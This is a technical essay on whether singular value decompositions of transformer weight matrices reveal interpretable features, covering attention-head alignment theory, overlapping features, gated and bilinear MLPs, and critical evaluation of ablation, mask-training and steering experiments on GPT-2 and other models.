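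Language models do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. AdamW's weight decay is not equivalent to the classical penalty, and developers usually stop training before the loss has converged. The equation also sums contributions from all examples, so it doesn't separate two features that are useful on different inputs.

### Attention heads

The most direct evidence for alignment comes from attention heads. A head scores how much a token r should attend to a token s by computing rᵀΩs, where Ω is the product of the head's query and key matrices. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) built a toy model in which every token is a sum of known feature vectors. The model learns the feature vectors and Ω together. One part of its loss rewards recovering which features a token contains, and another rewards attending to tokens when particular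 pairs of features are present.

With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one relevant pair, Ω developed a single large singular value, whose left and right singular vectors matched the pair's two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 relevant pairs, all 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors. In a smaller run, the pairs aligned one after another, starting with the most important, much like the modes in a linear network.

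The accompanying theorem concerns a head that has to detect one feature x₁ in the query token and one feature y₁ in the key token. Write Σ_X for the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all features of query tokens, and Σ_Y for the same sum over key tokens. After training, Ω has only one nonzero singular value, and its singular vectors are proportional to

Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁

Multiplying by the inverse matrix whitens the feature, which turns it away from directions it shares with others. If the query features are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the whitened version of x₁ is (1, −0.75), which is 37 degrees from x₁ and perpendicular to x₂. It is a good detector for x₁ because x₂ doesn't trigger it, but labeling it by its nearest tokens may give the wrong label.

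If the features are isotropic, meaning that they cover all directions evenly, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors match x₁ and y₁ exactly. In the theorem's proof, the task is to imitate a target head that already uses the whitened vectors. The theorem shows that training recovers this head, but it doesn't explain the whitening, which comes from the choice of target.

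Franco and colleagues also give a bound on the misalignment when features are only nearly isotropic. If the deviation from isotropy is the same for queries and keys, the bound is informative only for deviations below about 0.11 on their scale. They estimate the deviation in GPT-2 from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and get values between 10 and 55.

To test beyond the bound, they trained toy heads on fixed features with deviations of up to 50. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. But a random direction would already score about 0.61, because the score is the best match among ten singular vectors in ten dimensions. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X improved the match considerably, but doing this in a real model requires an estimate of the features.

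Real heads cannot be checked against known features, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If the singular vectors align with features and a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few singular triples should account for most of the attention score. They used a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. In the Pythia-160M heads known to matter for this task, one to four triples were typically enough to reach the head's score for a token relative to the others. When the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, the scores were no longer concentrated in a few triples. This is good evidence that the singular vectors of these heads are not arbitrary directions, though not that each represents a single feature.

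### Why the result does not carry over to MLPs

An attention head's score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product Ω. Rotating the hidden coordinates of both matrices together leaves Ω unchanged, so those coordinates have no special role. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden coordinate, so its hidden units do have a special role, which the SVD of a single weight matrix doesn't take into account.

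If a hidden unit detects x₁, the whitening argument suggests that its gate row should point roughly along Σ_X⁻¹x₁. This prediction applies only to individual neurons. The read directions of the whole gate projection combine thousands of such rows, and the theorem does not imply that these combinations match features.

Whether a singular direction coincides with a single feature also depends on the number of features. A head in the smallest GPT-2 has 64 dimensions, and most of the toy experiments gave the head fewer relevant pairs than dimensions. When there were more pairs than dimensions, the least important pairs shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value, and each of the others had its own. An MLP layer plausibly handles far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so features there may usually share singular directions.

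The toy model also moved its features to suit the head. Relevant features became nearly perpendicular to the others, which reduced interference and let several pairs align at once. In a full transformer, every attention head and MLP reads the same residual stream, so an arrangement that suits one matrix may not suit another. A gated MLP also has less need for perpendicular features, because a nearly closed gate can suppress a weak response to the wrong feature.

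Finally, the multi-pair experiments gave each pair a different importance, with target scores of 24, 21, 18 and 15 in one set of tests. Without such differences, the SVD may be unable to separate features even when they are perpendicular.

### Overlapping features

Suppose a down projection has two columns, the unit vectors a and b, which write two different features. Let c be their cosine, and assume it is positive. The write directions are the eigenvectors of aaᵀ + bbᵀ, and

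(aaᵀ + bbᵀ)(a + b) = (1 + c)(a + b)

(aaᵀ + bbᵀ)(a − b) = (1 − c)(a − b)

So the SVD returns the sum and difference of the two vectors, with singular values √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). Each original vector has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with the sum and, ignoring sign, √((1 − c)/2) with the difference.

| Cosine between a and b | Singular values | Cosine with the sum | Cosine with the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
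| 0.1 | 1.05, 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.14, 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 1.26, 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.38, 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

Surprisingly, the best match is worst when the features are almost perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.1, both write directions are more than 40 degrees from both features. (At exactly zero, the singular values are equal, so the SVD doesn't determine the directions.)

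The singular vectors can still have convincing labels. If a promotes "coffee" and b promotes "tea", their sum promotes hot drinks, and their difference promotes "coffee" at one end and "tea" at the other. Millidge and Black often found two aspects of one broad subject at opposite ends of a direction in GPT-2. Sums and differences of related features would produce this pattern even if the model never used the difference as a feature.

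Different strengths help. If a has length 2 and b has length 1, with a cosine of 0.1, the top write direction is only 1.9 degrees from a and the other is 7.6 degrees from b. For a small overlap c, the angle between the top direction and the stronger feature is roughly

c|b|² / (|a|² − |b|²)

in radians. The SVD therefore separates two features well when the gap between their squared lengths is large compared with their overlap. In a gated MLP, though, the free scale of each hidden unit affects these lengths.

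With three features in a plane, even equal angles don't help. Let their unit vectors be 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

The sum of their outer products is 1.5 times the identity, so both singular values are √1.5 ≈ 1.22 and any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as the write directions. At best, one write direction matches one feature, and the other is 30 degrees from the lines along the remaining two.

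These three vectors are isotropic in Franco and colleagues' sense. Isotropy produced perfect alignment for a head that needed only one feature pair, but it leaves the SVD with no preferred direction when a matrix writes all the features equally strongly.

Two perpendicular columns of length 1.22 would give the same singular values and the same possible write directions as the three vectors. The write directions depend only on the sum of the columns' outer products, and we can't recover the number of columns or their directions from that sum. The individual columns contain more information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites recent findings that the wide hidden layer gives more interpretable representations without any further decomposition.

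The SVD gives at most d perpendicular directions, so it can also leave out most features. Franco and colleagues used GPT-2 dictionaries with 24,576 entries in 768 dimensions. If every entry were a real feature, the 768 write directions of one matrix could match at most about 3% of them.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) suggests factorising a weight matrix as W ≈ CD instead of using the SVD. The inner dimension of this product equals the number of features, which can be much larger than either dimension of W. Many choices of C and D give the same W, so finding the right one requires a further assumption, such as that each feature uses few hidden units. The SVD avoids this ambiguity by requiring its directions to be perpendicular, but the features' directions may not be.

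### From the gate to the down projection

Let uᵢ be the hidden-side vector of the i-th gate triple and qⱼ the hidden-side vector of the j-th down triple. In a linear network, an input along the i-th read direction would produce the hidden pattern uᵢ, and the resulting output along the j-th write direction would be proportional to uᵢ·qⱼ. If each uᵢ matched qᵢ, the i-th read direction would affect only the i-th write direction.

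Balanced training produces this match in linear networks, but a gated MLP need not have it. If the hidden patterns in Llama 3 8B were unrelated, a typical cosine between uᵢ and qⱼ would be about 0.008, and the input would spread over thousands of write directions even before the nonlinearity changed the pattern. The order of singular values is therefore no reason to pair the gate's tenth read direction with the down projection's tenth write direction.

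A small gated MLP shows what the nonlinearity adds:

```
gate = | 2   1 |     up = | 1   1 |     down = | 2  0 |
       | 2  -1 |          | 1  -1 |            | 0  1 |
```

The gate's read directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with singular values 2.83 and 1.41. The write directions of the down projection are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). With SiLU as the activation function, the MLP gives these outputs:

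| Input | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.76, 1.76 | (3.52, 1.76) |
| (−1, 0) | 0.24, 0.24 | (0.48, 0.24) |
| (0, 1) | 0.73, 0.27 | (1.46, 0.27) |
| (0, −1) | 0.27, 0.73 | (0.54, 0.73) |
| (1, 1) | 5.72, 0 | (11.43, 0) |

An input along the top read direction produces output along both write directions. Reversing the input's sign changes the sign of both the gate and up values, so the output keeps its direction but shrinks by a factor of about seven. Reversing the sign of an input along the other read direction shifts the output from mostly the first write direction to mostly the second.

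The outputs aren't additive either. The separate outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) sum to about (5.0, 2.0), but the two inputs together give (11.43, 0). We therefore can't infer the layer's output for several active read directions from its output for each one alone.

### Bilinear MLPs

Removing the activation function makes an exact analysis possible. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied layers of the form

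MLP(x) = W_down(W_gate x ⊙ W_up x)

This layer is still nonlinear, since it multiplies two readings of the input, but its output along any chosen direction u is a quadratic function of x. With aⱼ, bⱼ and wⱼ for the gate row, up row and down column of unit j,

u·MLP(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = ½ Σ (u·wⱼ)(aⱼbⱼᵀ + bⱼaⱼᵀ)

The matrix Q is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … with real eigenvalues, and

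xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no cross terms. Because Q combines all three matrices, the free scale of the hidden units cancels. For the small MLP above without its activation function, the output along (1, 0) has

```
Q = | 4  3 |
    | 3  2 |
```

with eigenvalues 6.16 and −0.16. The top eigenvector is (0.81, 0.58), which is 36 degrees from the gate's top read direction. The gate's SVD misses this direction because it does not include the up projection or the chosen output.

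Pearce and colleagues found that the top eigenvectors in handwritten-digit classifiers often looked like strokes of the corresponding digit. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In small language models, they used output directions from SAEs and approximated each SAE feature's activation with its top two eigenvectors. For most features, the approximation had a correlation above 0.75 with the actual activation on inputs where the feature was active.

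One feature, for example, responds to negations such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its matrix Q had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue. Inputs for negative sentiment activated both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancelled out unless a negation was also present. Neither eigenvector alone corresponds to "negation" or "negative sentiment", so even this exact decomposition returns combinations of the interacting features.

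Removing the activation function raises the loss slightly. In a small model trained on children's stories, the loss was 1.337 without it, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared. Pearce and colleagues also converted the SwiGLU model TinyLlama-1.1B by gradually removing the nonlinearity during 400 million tokens of further training. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a model with the same extra training. An analysis of the converted model doesn't necessarily apply to the original.

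There is also an exact link to unmodified SwiGLU layers without biases. SiLU(a) equals a times the sigmoid of a, and the sigmoids of a and −a add up to 1. It follows that

MLP(x) + MLP(−x) = W_down(W_gate x ⊙ W_up x)

where MLP is the SwiGLU layer. The eigendecomposition therefore describes the sum of a Llama layer's responses to an input and its opposite. This is useful mainly when the gate values before SiLU are near zero, because the two responses are then almost equal. For strongly open or closed gates, it leaves out much of what the layer does on the actual input.

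The bilinear method still needs a meaningful output direction u. In a shallow classifier, u can be a row of the unembedding, but in deeper language models Pearce and colleagues took u from SAEs trained on activations. The results depended on the quality of those SAEs. In one test, training an SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation of the two-eigenvector approximation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the SAE's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

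Output directions can be found without data by stacking the matrices Q for all residual-stream coordinates into one d × d² matrix and taking its SVD. Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this only on handwritten digits, where the top output direction roughly separated digits with vertical lines from those with horizontal ones. These output directions are perpendicular and there are at most d of them, so the same problem with overlapping features applies to them as to the write directions of an ordinary down projection.

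## Testing directions by removing, masking and adding them

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by changing the model along that direction and measuring how its predictions change. They have deleted singular triples from the weights, trained masks that scale many triples at once, and added directions to the residual stream while the model runs.

### Removing a direction

To delete a triple with input direction v, output direction u and singular value s from a matrix M, one subtracts its rank-one term:

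M′ = M − s·uvᵀ

Removing the triple changes the output on an input x by −s(v·x)u and leaves the other triples' contributions unchanged. Because singular directions are perpendicular, M′ also equals M(I − vvᵀ) and (I − uuᵀ)M. Deleting a gate triple therefore makes the gates insensitive to v, and deleting a down triple stops the layer from writing along u. The last two formulas work for any unit vector, so it is easy to run the same test on other directions for comparison.

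Suppose we delete a write direction labelled "hot drinks" and the model becomes less likely to predict "coffee" and "tea" where the text calls for them. This shows that the layer's output along the direction contributed to those predictions, but not that the direction is a single feature. If the layer writes "coffee" and "tea" along separate unit vectors with a cosine of 0.1, the top write direction lies along their sum, and deleting it removes 55% of the squared length of each. Predictions of unrelated words hardly change, so the label seems right, but neither feature lies along the direction.

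A deletion that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. Other layers may write the same information, later layers may compensate for the loss, or the direction may matter only on inputs that the test text doesn't contain.

Deleting a triple also sets its reading, v·x, to zero, which may be far from its normal value. If v·x averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, zero is ten standard deviations away, and the damage may come from giving later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. Replacing v·x with its average μ avoids this problem. The output then changes by −s(v·x − μ)u, so the test removes only the variation along the direction. Using the average matters most for the first few singular directions, which often pick up a nearly constant component of the residual stream.

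In the gate projection, the effects of separate deletions don't add up. In the small gated MLP with gate rows (2, 1) and (2, −1) that served as an example earlier, the input (1, 1) gives these outputs:

| Gate triples deleted | Output | Loss in first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| none | (11.43, 0) | – |
| first | (2.92, 0) | 8.51 |
| second | (7.05, 0) | 4.38 |
| both | (0, 0) | 11.43 |

The two separate losses sum to 12.89, more than the layer's whole output. Ranking gate triples by the damage from deleting each one can therefore mislead if several of them work together.

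### Which directions to compare with

A random direction is a poor control by itself because it usually carries much less of the layer's output. Manvi and Tajreen found that the top write directions of Gemma-2-2B's down projection carried more than 1% of the output on average, compared with about 0.04% for a random direction. Deleting a top direction would therefore do more damage even if the direction had no particular meaning. A fairer control is a direction r with the same energy as the tested direction u, where the energy of r is the average of (r·y)² over the layer's outputs y. One can get such controls by drawing random mixtures of the other top write directions and keeping those with the right energy.

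Deleting a neighbouring singular direction is another useful control. If two triples have nearly equal singular values and deleting either has the same effect, it makes more sense to attribute the effect to the plane they span than to either direction alone.

The strictest control is a random rotation of the singular directions within the space they span. It tests whether the individual directions are special or only the space as a whole. The average damage can't answer this question, as a short calculation shows. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output y. To first order, deleting the component of y along a unit vector r changes the loss by

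−(g·r)(r·y)

For perpendicular unit vectors that span a space, these changes sum to −g·(Py), where Py is the part of y inside the space. Rotating the vectors within the space doesn't change this sum. So if the first-order estimate is accurate, removing one of 30 singular directions does the same damage on average as removing one of 30 rotated ones.

If singular directions correspond to features, deleting one should have a more selective effect than deleting a rotated version. Suppose deleting one singular direction hurts only predictions about politics, and deleting another hurts only predictions about business. After rotating the pair by 45 degrees, deleting either of the new directions would hurt both kinds of prediction.

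```
y = output of one MLP layer
on_text  = passages where the label predicts an effect
off_text = other passages with similar overall loss

controls = neighbouring singular directions
         + 20 random directions of equal energy
         + 20 directions from random rotations of the top 30

for r in [u] + controls:
    run the model with  y − (r·y − mean(r·y)) · r  in place of y
    on  = rise in loss on on_text
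    off = rise in loss on off_text
    record on, off and on − off
```

Researchers must choose the text before running the test, because almost any direction will appear selective if they label it based on the passages where it has the largest effect. Franco and colleagues used a rotation control for attention heads, but no comparable test of single directions in a gated MLP seems to exist.

### Edits to GPT-2, and rank reduction

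Millidge and Black used the subtraction formula to edit GPT-2 medium. Their main example is an attention head in layer 22, near the end of the model's 24 layers. They first removed one triple from the head's combined value and output matrix and computed the SVD again. The other directions remained, except for possible changes of sign. This would happen with any matrix, because the remaining terms already form an SVD of the edited matrix. The result therefore only confirms that the edit was done correctly.

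They then gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Deleting the head's "fire" direction lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting its other singular directions did. Deleting the "ice" direction raised the log-probability of "fire", so the head's output along that direction must have been lowering it on this prompt.

The comparison with the head's other directions is only a partial control, because their energies did not match. On a prompt about fire, a direction for an unrelated subject may have a reading near zero, so deleting it would do nothing whether or not it was a feature. The result shows that the head wrote along its "fire" direction when "fire" was a likely next word. This is encouraging, but it is a single example from a late layer, where the vocabulary projection already predicts the direct effect of a write direction quite well.

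Millidge and Black also report that deleting a direction from one MLP or one head had a relatively large effect on related tokens but was rarely enough to change the model's behaviour. They attribute this to processing being spread across many parts of the network, and suggest that a reliable edit would have to combine deletions in several places. They do not present an MLP edit in similar detail.

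Another line of work deletes many triples at once. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth Is in There*, introduced layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. It replaces a chosen weight matrix with its k largest terms:

M_k = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s_k u_k v_kᵀ

They found that reducing the matrices this way could improve accuracy on some question-answering tasks without further training, especially for MLP matrices in later layers. Staats and colleagues later argued against the general conclusion that small singular values are mostly noise, since deleting the smallest tenth of singular values from Pythia's MLP matrices did more harm than deleting groups from the middle.

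The two findings are compatible, because a model could lose some general knowledge and still answer one kind of question better. LASER searches for a layer, matrix and rank that help on a particular task, while Staats and colleagues removed singular values from every layer and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. Neither experiment tests a single direction, because each deletes large groups of singular triples at once.

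### Training a mask

Testing triples one at a time misses those that matter only in combination, and testing every combination is impossible. *Beyond Components*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, instead gives each triple a trainable mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the masked matrix computes

m₁s₁u₁(v₁·x) + m₂s₂u₂(v₂·x) + …

The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the masks on prompts for one task to minimise

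KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …)

The first term is the KL divergence, which is zero if the masked model's next-token probabilities p_m equal the original model's probabilities p, and grows as they move apart. The second term penalises every triple that stays switched on. With the paper's λ of 0.00015, keeping a triple fully on lowers the sum of the two terms only if it reduces the divergence by more than 0.00015.

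For the MLP matrices and the value-output matrices of attention heads, a low mask value doesn't set a triple's contribution to zero. It replaces the triple's normal reading with its reading on a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and calls for a different answer. If x′ is the input that the matrix receives on the corrupted prompt, the output is the sum over all triples of

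sᵢuᵢ[mᵢ(vᵢ·x) + (1 − mᵢ)(vᵢ·x′)]

This keeps each reading realistic on its own, though the combination may be one that no real prompt would produce. For the query-key matrices, which set a head's attention scores, the mask instead reduces a triple's contribution towards zero, because mixing scores from two prompts before the softmax could produce a misleading attention pattern.

Replacing a reading can give a very different result from deleting it. For the toy matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), a normal input of (1, 0) and a corrupted input of (0, 1) both have a component of 0.71 along the first read direction. Replacing the normal reading with the corrupted one therefore changes nothing, while deleting it sets it to zero. Along the second direction, the components are 0.71 and −0.71, so replacing the reading reverses its sign.

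| Change to the matrix | Output |
|---|---|
| none | (3, 4) |
| replace the first reading | (3, 4) |
| replace the second reading | (0, 5) |
| delete the first triple | (1.5, −0.5) |

Mask training would switch off the first triple because replacing its reading does not increase the loss, even though the triple supplies 90% of the squared output. The learned mask values therefore show which triples distinguish the normal prompts from the corrupted ones. A triple with a mask of zero can still be necessary for the model to work at all.

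When a small set of triples preserves the model's predictions, that set contains enough of the relevant difference between the two prompts. It doesn't follow that every triple in the set matters or that singular directions are the right units. Mask training can probably find a small sufficient set among many other kinds of direction. For any perpendicular unit vectors r₁, r₂, … that span the input space,

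Mx = (Mr₁)(r₁·x) + (Mr₂)(r₂·x) + …

so one can train masks on randomly rotated directions in exactly the same way. If singular directions are special, they should reach the same divergence with fewer masks switched on. Masks on individual MLP neurons would be another useful comparison. It would also be worth training the masks several times from different starting values, since a triple that survives only in some runs has a weaker claim to be important.

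### Results on three tasks

The experiments in *Beyond Components* use GPT-2 small. In the first task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that is not the subject of the last clause. In the second, called Greater-Than, the model completes the end year in a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" so that it is later than the start year. In the third, the model completes a question such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun. The researchers trained on 1,000 or 2,000 prompts per task.

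| | Names | Greater-Than | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples switched off | 91.32% | 95.21% | 96.81% |
| Triples kept (approximate count) | 3,200 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| KL divergence | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy, original model | 0.79 | not given | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, masked model | 0.70 | not given | 0.75 |
| Exact match | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The counts in the table are estimated from the matrix sizes. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, with 64 query-key triples and 65 value-output triples each. Its 12 MLPs have 769 input triples and 768 output triples each, including biases. The total is about 37,000 triples, and the masked model for the name task uses 3,200 of them. The paper describes the masks as activating only a handful of directions per layer, but 3,200 is about 270 per layer, or ten per matrix. That is still a lot of directions to explain for a task that people can describe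 in one sentence.

The paper also gives a higher sparsity figure for each task (98.66% for names), which includes directions whose singular values were practically zero before any masking. The lower figure is therefore more informative about the masks. The appendix says the higher figure covers the value-output matrices, but the percentages match a count over all components, including MLPs.

Exact match appears to be the share of prompts for which the masked and original models choose the same token. On the pronoun task, exact match is 0.86 and accuracy falls by only two points, so the masks preserve the model's behaviour fairly well. On the name task, accuracy falls by nine points. On Greater-Than, the two models agree on only a third of the prompts, so it is hard to accept the paper's claim that pruning over 95% of the directions for this task had minimal impact.

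The low exact-match figure may be partly due to the task. Many end years are correct, so the original model might give "28" a slightly higher probability than "29", and the masked model might do the reverse. This would explain why the divergence is close to the one for names while exact match is much lower. Adding up the probability of all valid years would have tested this explanation, but the paper reports no accuracy for this task.

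According to the paper, the trained masks reached a much lower divergence than keeping the triples with the largest singular values or keeping random ones. The appendix it cites for details gives no figures for either baseline, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The result is still evidence against ranking triples by singular value to explain a single task, since the inputs for that task may hardly use the triples with the largest values.

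Neither baseline tests whether singular directions are better than other directions. The masks were trained on data from the task and the baselines were not, so masks on rotated directions might also have beaten the baselines. The researchers acknowledge some of this, noting that fixing the singular vectors restricts what the masks can find, and that they assume without formal justification that singular directions match causally relevant functions.

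### What the masks found in attention and in MLPs

Almost everything the paper reports about single directions concerns attention heads. For the pronoun task, it lists value-output triples that write towards pronouns, with the average reading of each on masculine and feminine prompts. In the table below, multiplying the singular value by the difference between the two averages gives the average change in the head's output along the direction.

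| Triple | Top tokens | Singular value | Average reading, "he" prompts | Average reading, "she" prompts | Change in output | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 9, SV0 | her, she | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| Layer 10, head 9, SV1 | her, she | 7.87 | −0.241 | 0.512 | 5.9 | 0.82 |
| Layer 9, head 7, SV1 | his, he | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Layer 11, head 7, SV0 | herself, her | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |
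| Layer 6, head 3, SV30 | they, them | 4.64 | −0.196 | −0.114 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

The triple in layer 11, head 7 has the largest singular value and a clear list of feminine tokens, but its mask is practically zero. Its reading is nearly the same on both kinds of prompt, so it doesn't help to choose between "he" and "she". A large singular value or a coherent token list is therefore not evidence that a direction matters for a task. However, the triple also writes an output of length 17 on average, and masking can't show whether the model needs that constant output, because swapping in the reading from a corrupted prompt leaves the output almost unchanged.

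The paper explains the masks by how well the readings separate the two genders, but this can't fully explain them. The triples in layers 6 and 11 have about the same average change in output, yet training kept the layer 6 triple fully on. A change in layer 6 can affect the prediction through later layers, which could account for the difference.

A query-key triple can also look relevant to a task without being needed for it. On Greater-Than, one triple in head 1 of layer 9 gave its highest attention score to the start year's last two digits on 90.9% of prompts, but its mask value was 0.00003. Several other triples in the head also picked out those digits and had mask values of 1, so this one was probably redundant.

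The paper has weaker support for some of the functions it assigns to single triples. It describes one query-key triple in head 0 of layer 10 as favouring the correct name, which it did in about 54–59% of cases, where chance would give about 50% with two names to choose from. A triple in head 6 of layer 9 shows a much clearer separation, with attention scores that averaged 3.52 for names and −4.44 for verbs such as "went" and "gave".

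The paper has much weaker evidence for MLPs than for attention heads. The masks cover both MLP matrices, and about half of all the triples come from MLPs. A figure shows the mask values for each MLP layer on the name task, but the paper doesn't label any MLP direction or test one by itself. The overall percentages also combine attention heads and MLPs, so the 3,200 triples kept for the name task could be mostly in either. The conclusion that a single MLP contains several independent and interpretable computations is therefore extrapolated from the results for attention heads.

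GPT-2's MLP also has no gate. A gated MLP would need masks on three matrices, and replacing the reading of a gate triple would change how the hidden units respond to every up triple. The number of triples needed could be quite different.

### Adding a direction

To add a write direction u at some layer, one replaces the residual stream vector x with

x + αu

where α sets the size and sign of the change. This intervention is usually called steering. If the model then talks more about the subject in the direction's label, later layers respond to u in roughly the way the label suggests. The result doesn't show that the model ever writes along u by itself, since a model can respond to a vector that it never produces.

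Under superposition, adding u also changes the reading of every feature that isn't perpendicular to it. If u is the sum of the "coffee" and "tea" directions from the earlier example, adding it promotes both words, whether or not the model has a feature for hot drinks. Adding −u is a useful second test because u and −u can have unrelated labels.

The size of α should be set relative to the standard deviation of u·y, where y is the layer's normal output. One or two standard deviations is a realistic change, while 20 may break the model. The main control is a random direction of the same length, and neighbouring singular directions help show whether the effect is specific to the direction being tested. Manvi and Tajreen reported no random directions for comparison in their steering test, so it can't show that singular directions of blocks of the matrix are easier to steer with than arbitrary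 ones.

*Beyond Components* tested its pronoun directions by adding vectors to the final residual stream, just before the last normalisation and the unembedding. For each selected triple, with write direction u and reading a, the researchers took the average reading a′ on prompts of the opposite gender and added

c·s(a′ − a)u

With c = 1, this replaces the head's evidence about gender with a typical amount of evidence for the opposite gender. Larger values of c make this change larger. The table shows the share of correct pronoun predictions that changed to the opposite pronoun.

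| Directions swapped | Prompts | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all pronoun directions | "he" | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |
| all pronoun directions | "she" | 4.7% | 67.0% | 100% |
| masculine only | "he" | 8.9% | 43.0% | 100% |
| feminine only | "she" | 2.8% | 12.3% | 99.1% |

The paper's claim that these interventions flip the pronoun with perfect accuracy is true only of the amplified ones. At c = 5, the added vector is five times as large as a typical difference between masculine and feminine prompts. Because the vector is added right before the unembedding, a large enough multiple of any direction that favours "she" over "he" must change the prediction. The vocabulary projection had already shown that these directions favour one pronoun, so the flips at high values of c add little information.

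At c = 1, swapping the readings of a few triples flipped 83.5% of masculine prompts, so these triples normally carry much of the evidence for "he". The same swap flipped only 4.7% of feminine prompts, although it reduced the average log-odds advantage of "she" over "he" on those prompts from 2.84 to 1.01. The triples therefore contribute to "she" as well, but the model must get a good part of its evidence for "she" elsewhere. The paper doesn't compare these swaps with random directions or with rotations of the same triples. All the swapped directions belong to attention heads.

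### Detector-effector units

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) describes each rank-one part of an MLP matrix as a detector-effector unit. The detector is a singular vector that responds to a pattern in the input, and its response scales an effector vector that encodes the output's meaning. A method called Subspace Contribution Analysis measures how much each unit directly contributes to a prediction.

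This description is exact within one matrix. For an output matrix, however, the detector reads hidden units and not the residual stream, so it doesn't identify which property of the text activates the unit. For an input matrix, the effector is a pattern of hidden values. A unit that connects a property in the residual stream to an effect on that stream must cross the nonlinearity between the two matrices, where one read direction can affect many write directions. The paper's abstract doesn't explain how the method pairs detectors and effectors across the nonlinearity.

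One can test a proposed pairing by deleting a triple of the input matrix on many inputs and recording how the MLP's output changes:

W_out[f(W_in x) − f(W_in x − s(v·x)u)]

If the detector v has one effector, these changes should all lie close to a single line. The small gated MLP from the start of this section fails this test. Deleting its first gate triple changes the output by (8.51, 0) on the input (1, 1) and by (0, 4.25) on the input (1, −1). Both inputs have a reading of 1 along the first read direction, yet the two changes are perpendicular. The direction of the detector's effect depends on the rest of the input, so no single effector vector could describe it. GPT-2's ungated MLPs might do better on this test, and this would be simple to measure.

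According to the abstract, the approach is orders of magnitude more efficient than methods that train a separate model and maintains "weight fidelity", but the abstract gives no figures for either. A large gain in speed is plausible because computing an SVD takes little compute. Fidelity to the weights is weaker evidence than it may sound, since the full set of singular triples reproduces any matrix exactly, and so does a full set of randomly rotated directions. It matters more whether a few units reproduce the model's predictions, and whether they do so better than the same number of rotated ones.

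There is also a limit to what a direct contribution can measure. For an output triple with hidden-side vector q, the natural definition of the direct contribution to a token's score is

s(q·h)(G_t·u) / rms

where h is the vector of hidden values, G_t is the token's row of the unembedding including the final gains, and rms is the root mean square of the final residual stream. Apart from biases, these contributions add up exactly to the layer's direct effect on the score. They leave out indirect effects through later layers, so in early layers they could rank a triple as unimportant even if the prediction depends on it.

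## Comparison with directions learned from activations

The SVD requires its directions to be perpendicular, which makes them unique up to sign unless some singular values are tied. Other methods replace this requirement with another, for example that only a few directions should be active on any one token. Most of them need text to run the model on, and many also need a long training run.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

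An SAE rebuilds an activation vector r as

r̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where d₁, d₂, … are the directions in its dictionary and most of the coefficients a₁, a₂, … are zero. Training minimises |r − r̂|² while limiting the number of nonzero coefficients. A common version keeps only the largest coefficients in each batch of text, so that a token uses, say, 32 entries on average.

This limit can separate features that the SVD mixes. For the overlapping "coffee" and "tea" directions discussed earlier, the SVD returns the sum and the difference. In text that mentions one drink at a time, each mention takes one nonzero coefficient to describe with the original directions, but two with their sum and difference. SAE training therefore favours the original directions. It also tends to merge two features that always occur together, because one coefficient can then describe both.

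A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output. Each of its features pairs a read direction with a write direction across the whole layer, including the gate, which the SVD of separate matrices cannot do. However, a transcoder is a separate, simpler function that imitates the MLP. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to relate a transcoder's description of the layer to the weights. That also makes it hard to predict what an edit to the weights will do, or how the model will behave on a different kind of text.

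SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Braun and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries. The model's loss rose to the level it had reached after 10% of its training compute.

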